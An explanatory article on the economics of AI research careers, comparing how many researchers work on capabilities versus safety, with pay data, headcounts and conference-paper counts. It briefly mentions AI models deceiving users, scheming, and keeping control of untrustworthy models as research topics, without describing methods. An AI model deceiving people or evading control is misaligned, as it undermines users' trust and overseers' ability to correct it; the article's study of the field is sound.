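# Why most machine learning researchers work on capabilities: the economic explanations

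## Capability work, safety work and the economic terms

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn to perform tasks from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. It underlies nearly everything now called artificial intelligence (AI), including chatbots and coding assistants. Most researchers in the field try to make these systems more capable. A much smaller group, whose size depends on who is counted, tries to make them less likely to do harm. Some explanations of the gap start from pay, and others from academic rewards or researchers' beliefs about the danger. Another starts from the fact that a company whose AI system caused a disaster would pay for only part of the damage. Some people see nothing wrong with the present division.

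### Two kinds of research

Capability work is research that mainly aims to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. A team that trains a larger language model on more text so that it can solve harder programming problems does capability work. So does an engineer who finds a way to get the same answers from a model with half the computing power.

Safety work is research that mainly aims to reduce the chance or size of harm from AI systems. Examples include testing whether a new model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and removing dangerous biology from the text a model learns from. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which such filtering kept models from acquiring the knowledge at all.

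Capability research and safety research need different evidence. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), most AI research shows what a system can do, while safety research has to show what nobody can make the system do. Behaving well in 99.9 percent of trials would be an excellent result on most tests, but a safety claim has to account for the other 0.1 percent.

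Some research serves both aims. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind that people liked. Bengio and colleagues list the method among technical safeguards because it can teach a model to be helpful and harmless. But Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) point out in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences can also make a model more capable. Researchers dispute where to draw the line between the two kinds of work, and *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) denies that there is a canonical line. Classifying work by its main aim, as the definitions above do, settles many cases, but the rest require a judgement about what a team is mainly trying to achieve, which an outsider cannot always make.

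Researchers also disagree about how much the word "safety" covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems, including work on biased algorithms, misinformation and privacy. They also find that many people in the field, in practice, reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems. Counts of safety researchers at the same laboratory could therefore differ greatly depending on which definition is used.

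### Who employs the researchers

Universities employ professors, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students, who do both capability and safety work and publish much of it. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also do both kinds of work, using the same stock of chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that starts with 50 percent of its computing power in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. These shares are assumptions for a scenario, not measurements of an actual company, but they illustrate the competition for computing power, since a chip running a safety experiment can't train a stronger model or earn revenue at the same time.

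Many other firms, including chip makers, car manufacturers, banks and start-ups, also hire machine learning researchers, mostly to build or improve products. Nonprofits employ far fewer people. Some of them, such as the evaluator METR and the Center for AI Safety, exist largely to do safety work. Governments have also set up institutes. Staff at one of these, the UK AI Security Institute, test advanced models for dangerous abilities.

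The best figures on where AI researchers work cover the United States. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked published papers to census employment records and followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. By 2019, 68 percent of them worked in industry, up from 48 percent in 2001. "Industry" here means every employer outside higher education, so it would include a nonprofit laboratory as well as Google. The sample also excludes anyone who never published a paper, and the figures don't separate capability researchers from safety researchers.

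In these data, industry had over two thirds of the researchers at the end of the period and 95 percent of the patents, but only 32 percent of the papers. Judging the field by its journals and conferences would therefore overstate the role of universities relative to companies.

### Externalities, public goods and pay

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision and that the price does not reflect. The standard example is a factory that pays for its coal and workers but not for the illnesses its smoke causes in the town. Suppose a batch of goods costs the factory $80 to make and sells for $100, while the smoke does $50 of damage. The factory makes the batch because it earns $20, but society is $30 worse off once the town's losses are counted. For this reason, Helbling concludes in *Externalities*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund,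 that markets overproduce goods with negative externalities.

Economists have two classic remedies. Arthur Pigou suggested in 1920 that governments tax polluters by the amount of the harm. A $50 tax would turn the factory's $20 profit into a $30 loss, so it would not make the batch. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the parties could sometimes settle the matter themselves. Both sides would gain if the townspeople paid the factory between $20 and $50 to stop. As Helbling explains, such a bargain needs clear property rights, cheap negotiation and no important facts that only one side knows. It fails for greenhouse gases, which harm people all over the world. A bargain over the risks of AI would face much the same problem, since most of the people exposed to them have no dealings with any developer.

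Prices can also leave out benefits. A spillover is the part of a research result's value that goes to others who don't pay for it. For example, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and rival companies built their own products on it. Because a company collects only some of the value of what it discovers, it tends to do less research than would be best for society.

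Capability work may therefore have both positive and negative externalities. Spillover benefits to others can lead developers to do too little of it, while risks to outsiders can lead them to do too much. Determining which effect is larger requires a formal model with numbers, not just the definitions.

A public good is something people can use without leaving less for others, and nobody can stop those who did not pay from using it. For example, if Bob pays for a street lamp outside his house, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from walking in its light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry illustrates the problem this causes with a good that costs 150 and is worth 100 each to Bob and Sally. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 while Sally gains 100 without paying. Bob does better by keeping his money whatever Sally does, and the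 same is true for her, so if both are purely self-interested, neither pays and the good is not provided.

Scientific ideas are often public goods. When a researcher publishes a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its users, every developer can adopt it, and many other people become a little safer. This is one reason to expect a market to supply too little safety work, but it does not apply to all safety work. If a company can keep a technique secret or patent it, the company has a commercial motive to do the research, because it can sell a more dependable product.

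The last term is compensating differential, the pay a worker gives up for a job with features they value, or receives for one with features they dislike, as when a nurse earns extra for working nights. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) compared the job offers that individual postdoctoral biologists received and found that firms that let their scientists publish offered about 25 percent less on average. The result depends on comparing offers made to the same person, presumably because the ablest scientists can get both a high salary and the freedom to publish, which hides the trade-off in comparisons between people. A machine learning researcher who takes a lower salary to work on a problem they think important is making a similar exchange.

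### What moves researchers, and whether the result is good

People who argue about the shortage of safety researchers are often arguing about two different questions. One is the descriptive question of why researchers choose one job over another, and the other is the evaluative question of whether those private choices together produce a good result for society. A lopsided ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers isn't enough to answer either question. Car makers, for example, employ many more people to design and build cars than to crash-test them, and few people object to that proportion in itself.

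Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl (2015), in *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent*, built an economic model of career choice in which the two questions come apart cleanly. Each worker picks the profession and the hours that give the highest value of

U = y − T(y) − φ(h) + ψ

Here y is income, T(y) the tax on it, φ(h) the burden of working h hours, and ψ the nonfinancial satisfaction the profession gives. A "calling" in the paper is a profession with modest pay and a high ψ. Externalities enter the model separately, through the effect of one profession's output on the productivity of people in others. Workers take those effects as given when they choose a profession. The formula for U therefore describes how people choose professions, and it applies equally whether their work helps or harms others.

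The difference can be very large. In their calculations, Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl used other researchers' estimates that medical research brings others benefits worth more than 15 percent of national income, and that the finance industry captures 1.4 percent of national income from others without producing anything. They call such estimates highly uncertain. Still, a gifted graduate might enter either profession for the same mix of salary and interest, with opposite effects on everyone else.

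Most explanations of why more researchers work on capabilities than on safety are descriptive. On the pay account, researchers go where companies offer money, computing power and jobs, mostly for work that improves their products. On the credit account, academia rewards the kind of results capability work produces, such as higher scores on well-known tests. On the belief account, most researchers think a catastrophe is unlikely or far off, so they see no strong reason to switch to safety work.

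According to the externality account, developers would bear only part of the loss from a disaster, so they do more dangerous capability work and less safety work than they would if they bore all of it. Competition may make this worse, because a company that delays a release for further testing can lose customers to one that does not. Defenders of the present division of work reply that it is sound or already correcting itself, because capability work brings great benefits, some of it makes systems safer, and customers and regulators give companies reasons to invest in safety. These arguments bear mainly on the evaluative question of whether the division is a good one.

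The externality account can therefore be true together with the pay account or the credit account. Suppose a new PhD has one offer of $600,000 to improve a frontier developer's coding model and another of $250,000 to test models at a nonprofit, and she takes the first for the money. The pay account explains her choice. If her work adds to a risk that her employer will not have to pay for, the externality account also correctly describes how her choice affects other people. If she had chosen the job for its prestige, the credit account would explain her choice better, and the externality account would still apply. She would have made the same choice if there were no risk, because the risk did not affect either salary. For the same reason, nobody can infer the size of an externality from the jobs that researchers choose.

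The externality and pay accounts are not fully separate. A developer that expected to pay for the harm it caused would probably cut some capability posts and add some safety posts, and the two offers in the example would move closer together. To that extent, the externality account helps explain the salaries in the pay account. Bengio and colleagues similarly write that when harms fall on third parties, firms may have too little incentive to pay for research that would reduce them. Conscience also links the two accounts, since a researcher who worries about strangers may have a lower ψ in a capability job and accept less money to avoid it.

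Neither link puts the pay account in conflict with the externality account. Evidence that researchers follow salaries supports the pay account but is not evidence for or against the externality account. It would count against the credit and belief accounts, which offer other explanations for the same decisions, though each of these explanations may be true of different people.

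## How many researchers do each kind of work

No register records which AI researchers work on capabilities and which on safety, so counts of the two groups rely on staff pages, job titles or published papers. Safety researchers are a small minority in every count, and most counts put them at between 2 and 12 percent of the total. Much of the spread comes from disagreement about what counts as safety work and which total to compare it with.

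### People at safety organisations

The most detailed public headcount of the safety field, from September 2025, is about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in non-technical work. The same person counted 300 and 100 in 2022. A full-time equivalent is one person working full time, or several people whose part-time work adds up to that.

The compiler searched for organisations that focus on safety, partly with an AI research tool, and then guessed the size of each from its website, its publications and its staff's LinkedIn profiles. On the technical list, the UK AI Security Institute has 50 people, Anthropic 40, METR 31, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. The non-technical list includes 50 people at the European Union's AI Office and 20 at the campaign group Pause AI. Many of those 500 are therefore not researchers.

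The technical entries add up to 645 people, about 240 of whom work at organisations founded in 2023 or later. The field has therefore grown, but part of the apparent doubling comes from a better search, since the compiler's second count added some organisations that already existed in 2022.

Readers who worked at listed organisations said some figures were too low and others too high. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which has 10 people on the list, said the true number was about 18 and that many Chinese groups were missing. An employee of a Cambridge centre with 25 people on the non-technical list thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Apart Research appeared twice, with 10 people in one entry and 40 in the other.

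The largest group left out is probably people who do safety research at places not known for it, such as ordinary computer science departments. Conference papers give a rough idea of their number. Three leading machine learning conferences have accepted roughly 2,300 safety papers since 2019. Only about 600 of these had a verified link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder, even though the list of organisations included the frontier developers.

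Counting authors gives a much larger number than counting staff. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Using a broad definition of safety, they found 9,634 people who had written only safety papers, of whom 1,233 had written more than one.

The figures of 9,634 authors and 600 full-time equivalents are more consistent than they look. If each author had spent three months on safety research during those six years, they would have done about 2,400 years of work in total, or an average of 400 full-time equivalents. Three months is only an assumption, but many of those who wrote only one paper were presumably students or engineers who soon returned to other work.

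In January 2023 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people were working directly to prevent an AI-related existential catastrophe. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* gives a 90 percent interval from 200 to 1,000 and adds about 800 people in supporting roles. The 2025 headcount is just as uncertain but has no such interval. It is probably already too low, since research fellowships in the field expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026 alone.

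Comparing the two groups also requires a count of capabilities researchers, and the obvious ones aren't suitable. Dividing the 600 safety workers by the 42,000 American researchers in Akcigit and colleagues' data gives 1.4 percent, but this compares a worldwide count for one year with a national count over two decades that includes safety researchers.

### Staff at four frontier developers

A count within particular companies avoids that mismatch. In March 2026 a Bloomberg columnist reported in Mint that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had declined to say how many people they employed on safety. The columnist had then asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to find out. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and identified 373 people who worked full time on making AI systems safe and trustworthy, about 3.4 percent of more than 11,000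 employees.

Glass.ai tried to find as many people as it could. It included people who keep the companies' products secure, fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws. It found 119 people at Anthropic, about three times the 40 on the list from six months earlier. Recruitment may explain some of the difference, but the earlier list was mainly meant to cover teams that do technical safety research full time.

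OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the numbers were too low. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates" the people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. The objection is reasonable, because an engineer who trains the main model to refuse dangerous requests may have the same job title as one who trains it to write better code, and nobody could tell them apart on LinkedIn. But none of the three companies gave its own figure, so outsiders can't tell how large the error is.

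The 3.4 percent is also a share of all employees, including those in sales, recruitment and law, rather than a share of researchers. Suppose 4,000 of the 11,000 did research. If all 373 safety staff were researchers, safety would make up 9 percent of the research staff. If only 200 of them were, the share would be 5 percent. A fair comparison has to remove the non-researchers from both numbers, and the public data don't allow that.

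Staff numbers also leave out computing power, and a small team with many chips may get more done than a large team with few. In September 2026, Anthropic began reporting its allocation of computing power in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. How a company allocates computing power is a separate measure of its priorities, and it could differ considerably from how the company allocates staff.

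### Articles and conference papers

Papers are easier to count than people because titles and abstracts are public. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, ran the widest search. Its staff trained a machine learning model to pick out safety articles from a database of hundreds of millions of academic works. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, around 2 percent of all AI research.

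ETO used a very broad definition that covers anything commonly linked to AI safety or security, and warns that its model sometimes includes irrelevant articles. ETO left out articles published only in Chinese. In newer ETO data, American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles between 2019 and 2024, or 21 percent of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide.

Other counts cover only the conferences where machine learning researchers most want to publish. One project had a language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026. The model classified 9 papers from 2019 and 999 from 2026 as safety papers, a rise from 0.3 to 8.3 percent of accepted papers. The 2026 figure doesn't yet include NeurIPS, the largest of the three conferences.

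In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) applied a similar method to 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, adding meetings on language processing and AI ethics. One language model screened every paper and kept doubtful cases. A second reviewed the 3,172 candidates and removed those in which safety was only a minor topic, leaving 2,182. Safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, with most of the increase after 2023.

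Silva also tested how much the labels depended on the choice of model. A model from a different company agreed with 98 percent of the decisions to keep or drop a paper during screening. The two models agreed less often on whether safety was central to a paper. They gave the same answer 85 percent of the time, which corresponds to 0.46 after a correction for chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A human reader examined 34 of those disagreements and judged the original label right in 29. Neither check can catch a paper that both models misread in the same way.

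Keyword searches are simpler and tend to give higher figures. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched titles and abstracts at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the main language processing conferences, and counted more than 2,000 safety papers in 2025. That was about 12 percent of all papers, up from 9 percent in 2022. The count includes papers on hate speech and factual errors by chatbots. Keywords can also mislead, since "alignment" may refer to an AI system's values or to lining up two medical images.

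Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, also uses keywords to count papers on "responsible AI", a category that includes fairness, privacy and explainability as well as safety and security. These made up about 8 percent of the papers at each of four general AI conferences in 2025.

| Count | Years | What it includes | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | 2018–2023 | Safety, very broadly defined | AI articles with English titles and abstracts | about 2% |
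| Roytburg and Miller | 2020–2025 | Safety, broadly defined, without ethics | 102,329 papers, twelve conferences | 2.8% |
| Silva | 2020–2025 | Safety, narrowly defined | 69,290 papers, ten conferences | 3.1% |
| Silva | 2025 | Safety, narrowly defined | 20,160 papers, ten conferences | 6.4% |
| Three-conference project | 2019–2026 | Safety, narrowly defined | 55,794 papers | 4.2% |
| Three-conference project | 2026, partial | Safety, narrowly defined | ICLR and ICML papers | 8.3% |
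| Stanford HAI | 2025 | Responsible AI | Papers at four general conferences | about 8% |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | 2025 | Safety keywords, including hate speech and factual errors | About 18,000 papers | about 12% |

### What the developers publish

None of these counts describes research inside the frontier developers very well, because industry publishes few papers relative to the number of researchers it employs. Classifying what the companies publish on their own websites can give a closer look.

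In January 2026, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to judge, from titles alone, whether each of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index was mainly about safety. The share about safety had fallen clearly since 2021 at Anthropic, while it had risen at OpenAI and risen slightly at Google DeepMind.

The trends are weaker evidence than they may seem. Anthropic published about 17 posts a year (86 over five years), so a few product announcements can noticeably change the share. The analysis also counts a blog post and a scientific paper equally. Its author suggests that Anthropic may be doing as much safety research as before, while its capability teams have become more eager to publicise their work.

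A more serious difficulty is that companies choose what to publish. One commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* objected that frontier developers rarely share research that improves their best models, though many still publish useful safety work. Publishing a better training method helps a company's competitors, whereas publishing a safety paper usually harms it less and may improve its reputation.

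This kind of selection can make safety's share of research look much larger than it is. Suppose a developer has 1,000 capability projects and 100 safety projects, and publishes 5 percent of the capability projects and half of the safety projects. It would publish 50 of each, so safety would make up half of its published research but only 9 percent of all its research. Some safety work stays private too, and safety researchers at Google DeepMind have reportedly found it harder than their peers elsewhere to get permission to publish. But the commercial reason for secrecy applies mostly to capability work, so published shares probably overstate how much of these companies' research is about safety.

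### Definitions, dates and denominators

Two counts of safety research give nearly the same share but cover quite different work. Safety papers make up 2.8 percent of Roytburg and Miller's collection and 3.1 percent of Silva's. Silva also compared the labels on 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety and that appeared in both collections. Silva's screening put only 27 percent of them under safety, with 32 percent under general machine learning, 31 percent under reliability (for example, work on making image classifiers robust), and 10 percent under ethics.

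Nearly a third of the work that one study counts as safety is classified as ordinary machine learning in the other. Some of that work used safety vocabulary in a different sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning. The two totals roughly agree partly by coincidence. One reason is that Roytburg and Miller's collection stops before the 2025 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML.

How broadly safety is defined affects both its measured share of research and how that share changes over time. Safety's share grew about thirteenfold in five years under Silva's narrow definition, while Stanford HAI's broader category has stayed near 8 percent since 2019. These findings can both be right, because the broader category includes fairness, privacy and explainability, which were already established topics in 2019, while safety in Silva's sense hardly existed at these conferences.

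Some of the growth is also relabelling, because Silva's rules count a paper on tricking an image classifier as reliability but a paper on tricking a language model as safety. A researcher who moved from image classifiers to chatbots in 2023, as many did, could have been newly counted under safety while doing much the same research. The growth is therefore weaker evidence that the shortage is correcting itself.

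Narrower definitions of safety make its share much smaller. Stanford HAI classed 641 of its 1,521 responsible AI papers as security and safety, so counting only those would lower the 8 percent share to 3 or 4 percent. Silva counted 28 papers in six years, or about one in 2,500, on four subjects closely tied to catastrophic risk: keeping control of untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk. The three-conference project found more, about 100 papers in the same four categories, partly because it includes 2026. Both counts leave out workshop papers, preprints and company reports, where much of this research appears, so they are a better measure of what conferences accept than of how many people study these subjects.

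Safety's share of papers depends on which years are counted, because its growth is so recent. In Silva's data, safety made up 1.5 percent of papers in 2023 and 4.0 percent in 2024. ETO's figure of 2 percent is an average over the years up to 2023, so it leaves out most of that increase. Averaging also lowers the figure in the three-conference project, where safety makes up 4.2 percent of all papers since 2019 but 8.3 percent of those from 2026.

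The estimate also depends on which venues are counted. If 45,000 articles are 2 percent of AI research, ETO's total is around two million. A collection that large can include thousands of articles that apply standard methods to crop yields or hospital scans and could hardly have been about safety. The leading conferences accept only a small part of this literature, and the people who publish there are closer to the group that might realistically choose between safety and capability work.

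In 2025 Silva's ten conferences accepted 1,282 safety papers, 1,213 ethics papers and 17,665 others, or about 14 others for each safety paper. Many of the others present ways to make models more accurate or cheaper to run, but the category also includes learning theory, linguistic analysis and reliability. If half of them were capability papers, there would be about 7 capability papers for each safety paper. Counting only capability work would also lower the ratios from ETO's figures, which give 49 other articles for each safety article, and from Chalkidis and Søgaard's, which give about 7. The ratio of capability to safety research is probably higher at frontier developers than at the conferences, because much of the developers' capability research is never published.

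## The case that pay, computing power and company demand decide

Companies employ about two thirds of American AI researchers, and they hire mainly for work that raises sales or cuts costs. If a company spends $5 billion a year running its models for customers, an engineer who makes them 1 percent cheaper to run saves it $50 million a year. The company could pay her $5 million of that and keep the rest. A researcher who finds a reliable way to tell when a model is deceiving people might do more good, but the company would have trouble charging anyone for the method.

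According to the pay account, this difference in revenue explains most of the gap between capability and safety research. Companies create more capability jobs and give the researchers in them more computing power. Researchers choose among the jobs that exist, and students train for the ones they expect to find. Companies fund some safety work for the same reason. Few customers would buy a model that leaks their files, so companies pay people to prevent leaks.

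The account can be true even if researchers aren't greedy and do care about danger. If a company fills 90 capability posts and 10 safety posts, 90 percent of its new researchers will work on capabilities, even if half of them would have preferred safety.

### How a researcher chooses between two offers

The career model of Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl weighs take-home pay against the burden and the satisfaction of a job. For two offers with the same hours, it reduces to one comparison. A researcher takes the capability job if

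(1 − t) × G > V

Here G is the extra salary in the capability job, t is the tax rate on that extra salary, and V is the take-home pay she would give up each year to do safety work instead.

A researcher who worries about AI risk might have a $250,000 offer to test models at a nonprofit. If she would give up as much as $150,000 a year after tax to do that work, and pays 40 percent tax on any extra income, a capability job would have to pay $150,000 ÷ 0.6, or $250,000, more before tax to match the offer. She would turn down a capability job at $450,000, be undecided at $500,000, and accept one at $600,000.

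Computing power and access to unreleased models can lower the salary the developer has to offer. If the developer can provide both and the nonprofit can't, and she values them at $60,000 a year, she needs only $90,000 more in take-home pay to switch. The required gap in pre-tax salary falls to $150,000, so the developer can hire her for $400,000.

If the same developer offered her a safety post at $400,000, with the same chips and models, she would prefer it to both of the other jobs. Her salary and values would be unchanged, and which job she took would depend on whether the company had a safety opening.

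V may also grow with income. Someone earning $1 million usually cares less about an extra $100,000 than someone earning $100,000 does, so a researcher might think of the sacrifice as a percentage of her pay. If salaries rise everywhere and both of her offers double, the gap between them in dollars doubles too. A researcher with a fixed V may then switch to capability work, while one who thinks in percentages stays because the percentage gap hasn't changed.

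### Pay and moves between universities and industry

The best evidence on actual salaries comes from Akcigit and colleagues, whose data include quarterly earnings from state unemployment insurance records. As industry's share of AI researchers grew, industry pay rose far faster than university pay, especially at the top.

| Earnings needed to be in the | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% in industry | $595,000 | $1,940,000 |
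| Top 1% in universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Top 10% in industry | $236,300 | $517,300 |
| Top 10% in universities | $183,500 | $185,700 |

These figures are in 2015 dollars and include income from exercised stock options but not the value of options still held, so they probably understate the best industry pay packages. Average university pay for AI researchers fell 22 percent after inflation, though Akcigit and colleagues attribute much of this to growing numbers of doctoral students and part-time teachers in the sample.

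The timing fits the pay account fairly well. Top industry pay rose sharply after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image recognition contest by a wide margin and large companies began competing for the few people who could build such systems. About 4.4 percent of university AI researchers under 40 left for industry in 2010, compared with 6.6 percent in 2021. After the transformer appeared in 2017, the increase among younger researchers came entirely from moves to large, long-established companies, while moves to smaller or newer firms stayed flat.

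Akcigit and colleagues compared AI researchers who left universities for industry between 2004 and 2018 with those who moved from one university to another. A comparison with researchers who stayed put would have exaggerated the reward for leaving, because people who change jobs often get a raise wherever they go. Three years after the move, the earnings of those who went to industry had risen 63 percent relative to the other group. For scientists in all fields, the same comparison gives a rise of 23 percent. The AI researchers who went to industry also published 65 percent fewer papers and received 530 percent more patents, though from a base of only 0.06 patents a year.

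The 63 percent may partly reflect catching up. Before they moved, the leavers earned on average about 37 percent less than people who moved between universities, and many may have been postdocs taking their first well-paid job. The comparison also covers an older market, since the last of these moves came four years before ChatGPT appeared and the earnings data end in 2021.

Later reports suggest that industry's pull on researchers has grown. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, cite a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to one researcher. They also cite a model in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. That ratio compares two extremes that differ in both age and reputation, so it is a poor guide to what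 a typical researcher does. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a broader finding by Ahmed and colleagues that 70 percent of new PhDs in the field go straight into industry.

Moving to a company also seems to change what researchers study. *Towards Industrial Convergence* cites several studies in which AI research with company involvement concentrated on fewer tasks and methods. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) summarises a study of 143,000 researchers by Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025), which found that researchers' papers became less novel and less cited the longer they spent in industry. Companies may keep their most original results secret, which would explain some of this decline. Still, both findings are what one would expect if employers influence the choice of topic.

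None of this evidence distinguishes capability work from safety work. In Akcigit and colleagues' data, a professor who joins a safety team at Google looks the same as one who joins to improve its advertising. They suggest in their conclusion that commercial incentives may lead companies to give less weight to long-term research on robustness, alignment and safety, which universities are well placed to do, but they don't test the idea. Their results support the claim that researchers move towards money and resources, but this explains the shortage of safety researchers only if the money and resources are concentrated in capability work.

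### Why a few researchers earn so much

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough pay levels of $50,000 for a postdoc, about $1 million for most researchers at a frontier developer and more than $30 million for the stars. Epoch AI argues that the stars may be only slightly better than their colleagues, and explains the pay gap by what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect, in which a small advantage in ability brings a much larger reward. For example, hardly anyone remembers who came second to Usain Bolt in the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics, though Bolt won by only 0.12 seconds.

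The effect occurs only when one person's work can reach a very large market and several good people can't replace one excellent person. A plumber can fix only one sink at a time, so the best plumber can't earn a hundred times as much as an average one. By contrast, an improvement to a chatbot reaches hundreds of millions of users at once.

When computing power is limited, it is hard for a company to make up for weaker researchers by hiring more of them. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer can run ten large experiments at a time. The best researcher learns something useful from three of them, and a very good one learns something from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they learn from the same two. If each useful result adds $50 million to profits, the best researcher's one extra result means the company could pay them almost $50 million more than the next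 best.

Rivalry can push a researcher's pay above what the work is worth to society. Suppose two companies are equally likely to win a market that will bring the winner $20 billion in profit. A researcher who raises one company's chance from 50 to 51 percent adds $200 million to its expected profit. But the other company's chance falls to 49 percent, so its expected profit drops by the same amount. Customers benefit only if the researcher also makes the product better or brings it out sooner, and that benefit could be much smaller than $200 million. Epoch AI raises this as a possibility and compares it to high-frequency traders spending huge sums to trade slightly faster, with almost no benefit to anyone else.

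The superstar effect also applies to safety work, since a method that stops a model from helping with bioweapons reaches every user. But companies pay star salaries where a slight lead over rivals brings in much more money, and a better coding model does that more often than a better safety test. Epoch AI also notes that top researchers know trade secrets, including the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run. That gives rivals another reason to bid for people who have worked on the main models.

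There are too few star researchers for their salaries to explain what thousands of ordinary researchers work on. Those salaries could still affect how many people work on capabilities if students choose their subjects hoping to join the stars, or if, as Sanders and Schneier suggest, experts on modest salaries see what the stars earn and reconsider their careers.

### Whether researchers accept less to do safety work

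If many researchers care about safety, employers might be able to hire them for less. Stern found that job offers to biologists paid about 25 percent less when they allowed publishing, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Stern's 1999 working paper used 166 offers to 66 biologists, each of whom had at least two. The biologists said whether they could publish for 116 of the offers, and 91 percent of those allowed it, so the estimate depends on roughly ten offers that did not. The discount became smaller and only marginally significant when Stern left out university jobs.

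Offers in the survey with stronger incentives to publish also paid less, as did offers that let people continue their earlier research, although the second result weakened once Stern controlled for the type of employer. The 25 percent discount appears only in comparisons of offers to the same person. Comparing the average salaries of safety and capability researchers could therefore mislead, since the two groups may differ in ability or experience.

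Scientists also vary a great deal in how much they value publishing. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering doctoral students who were about to look for work. Some would refuse almost any sum to give up publishing, but more than a third of those most likely to seek industrial research jobs would give it up without extra pay. Their earlier paper, *A taste for science?* (2010), reported that doctoral students who preferred industry cared more about salary and access to resources than those who preferred a university.

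This variation matters because an employer doesn't have to attract everyone. If a third of new machine learning PhDs don't mind whether they work on capabilities or safety, a company can fill many capability posts from that third at ordinary salaries, without raising pay to attract the most worried researchers. A safety organisation with few posts can hire the people who care most, and they may accept low pay. Salaries in the two kinds of work could therefore be close even though many researchers have strong preferences.

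### Pay for different roles at the same developer

Applying Stern's method to AI would require researchers who had received both a safety offer and a capability offer. Job adverts allow a rougher comparison, because developers publish salary ranges for individual posts. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Post-Training* (2026) and *Research Engineer / Research Scientist* (2025) advertise capability work on agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. A third OpenAI advert is for work on retrieval, which lets a model look up information. OpenAI's safety adverts include *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) and *Researcher*, an interpretability post that involves studying what happens inside a model. OpenAI has also advertised for an alignment researcher and a researcher in alignment oversight.

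Anthropic's job adverts allow two comparisons between alignment and pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. The first is between *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) and a pretraining advert that appeared about a month later, which a job board reposted as Serendipath's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, Pre-training* (2026). The second is between two undated adverts, one for alignment and one for pretraining.

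| Advert | Post | Kind of work | Date | Base salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agent post-training | Capability | April 2026 | $295,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | Capability | September 2025 | $295,000–$530,000 |
| OpenAI | Retrieval | Capability | Undated | $445,000–$555,000 |
| OpenAI | Misalignment research | Safety | April 2026 | $295,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI | Interpretability | Safety | Undated | $380,000–$500,000 |
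| OpenAI | Alignment | Safety | Undated | $295,000–$500,000 |
| OpenAI | Alignment oversight | Safety | Undated | $250,000–$445,000 |
| Serendipath, for Anthropic | Pretraining | Capability | April 2026 | $350,000–$850,000 |
| Anthropic | Alignment science | Safety | March 2026 | $350,000–$500,000 |
| Anthropic | Pretraining | Capability | Undated | $340,000–$425,000 |
| Anthropic | Alignment | Safety | Undated | $315,000–$340,000 |

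OpenAI posted the agent and misalignment adverts five days apart, with identical salary ranges. Across its seven adverts, the midpoint of the range averages about $428,000 for capability jobs and $389,000 for safety jobs, a difference of 10 percent. At Anthropic, the two 2026 ranges start at the same salary, but the top of the pretraining range is $350,000 higher. The pretraining advert may cover more senior people, or Anthropic may pay its best pretraining researchers much more, as the superstar effect would predict.

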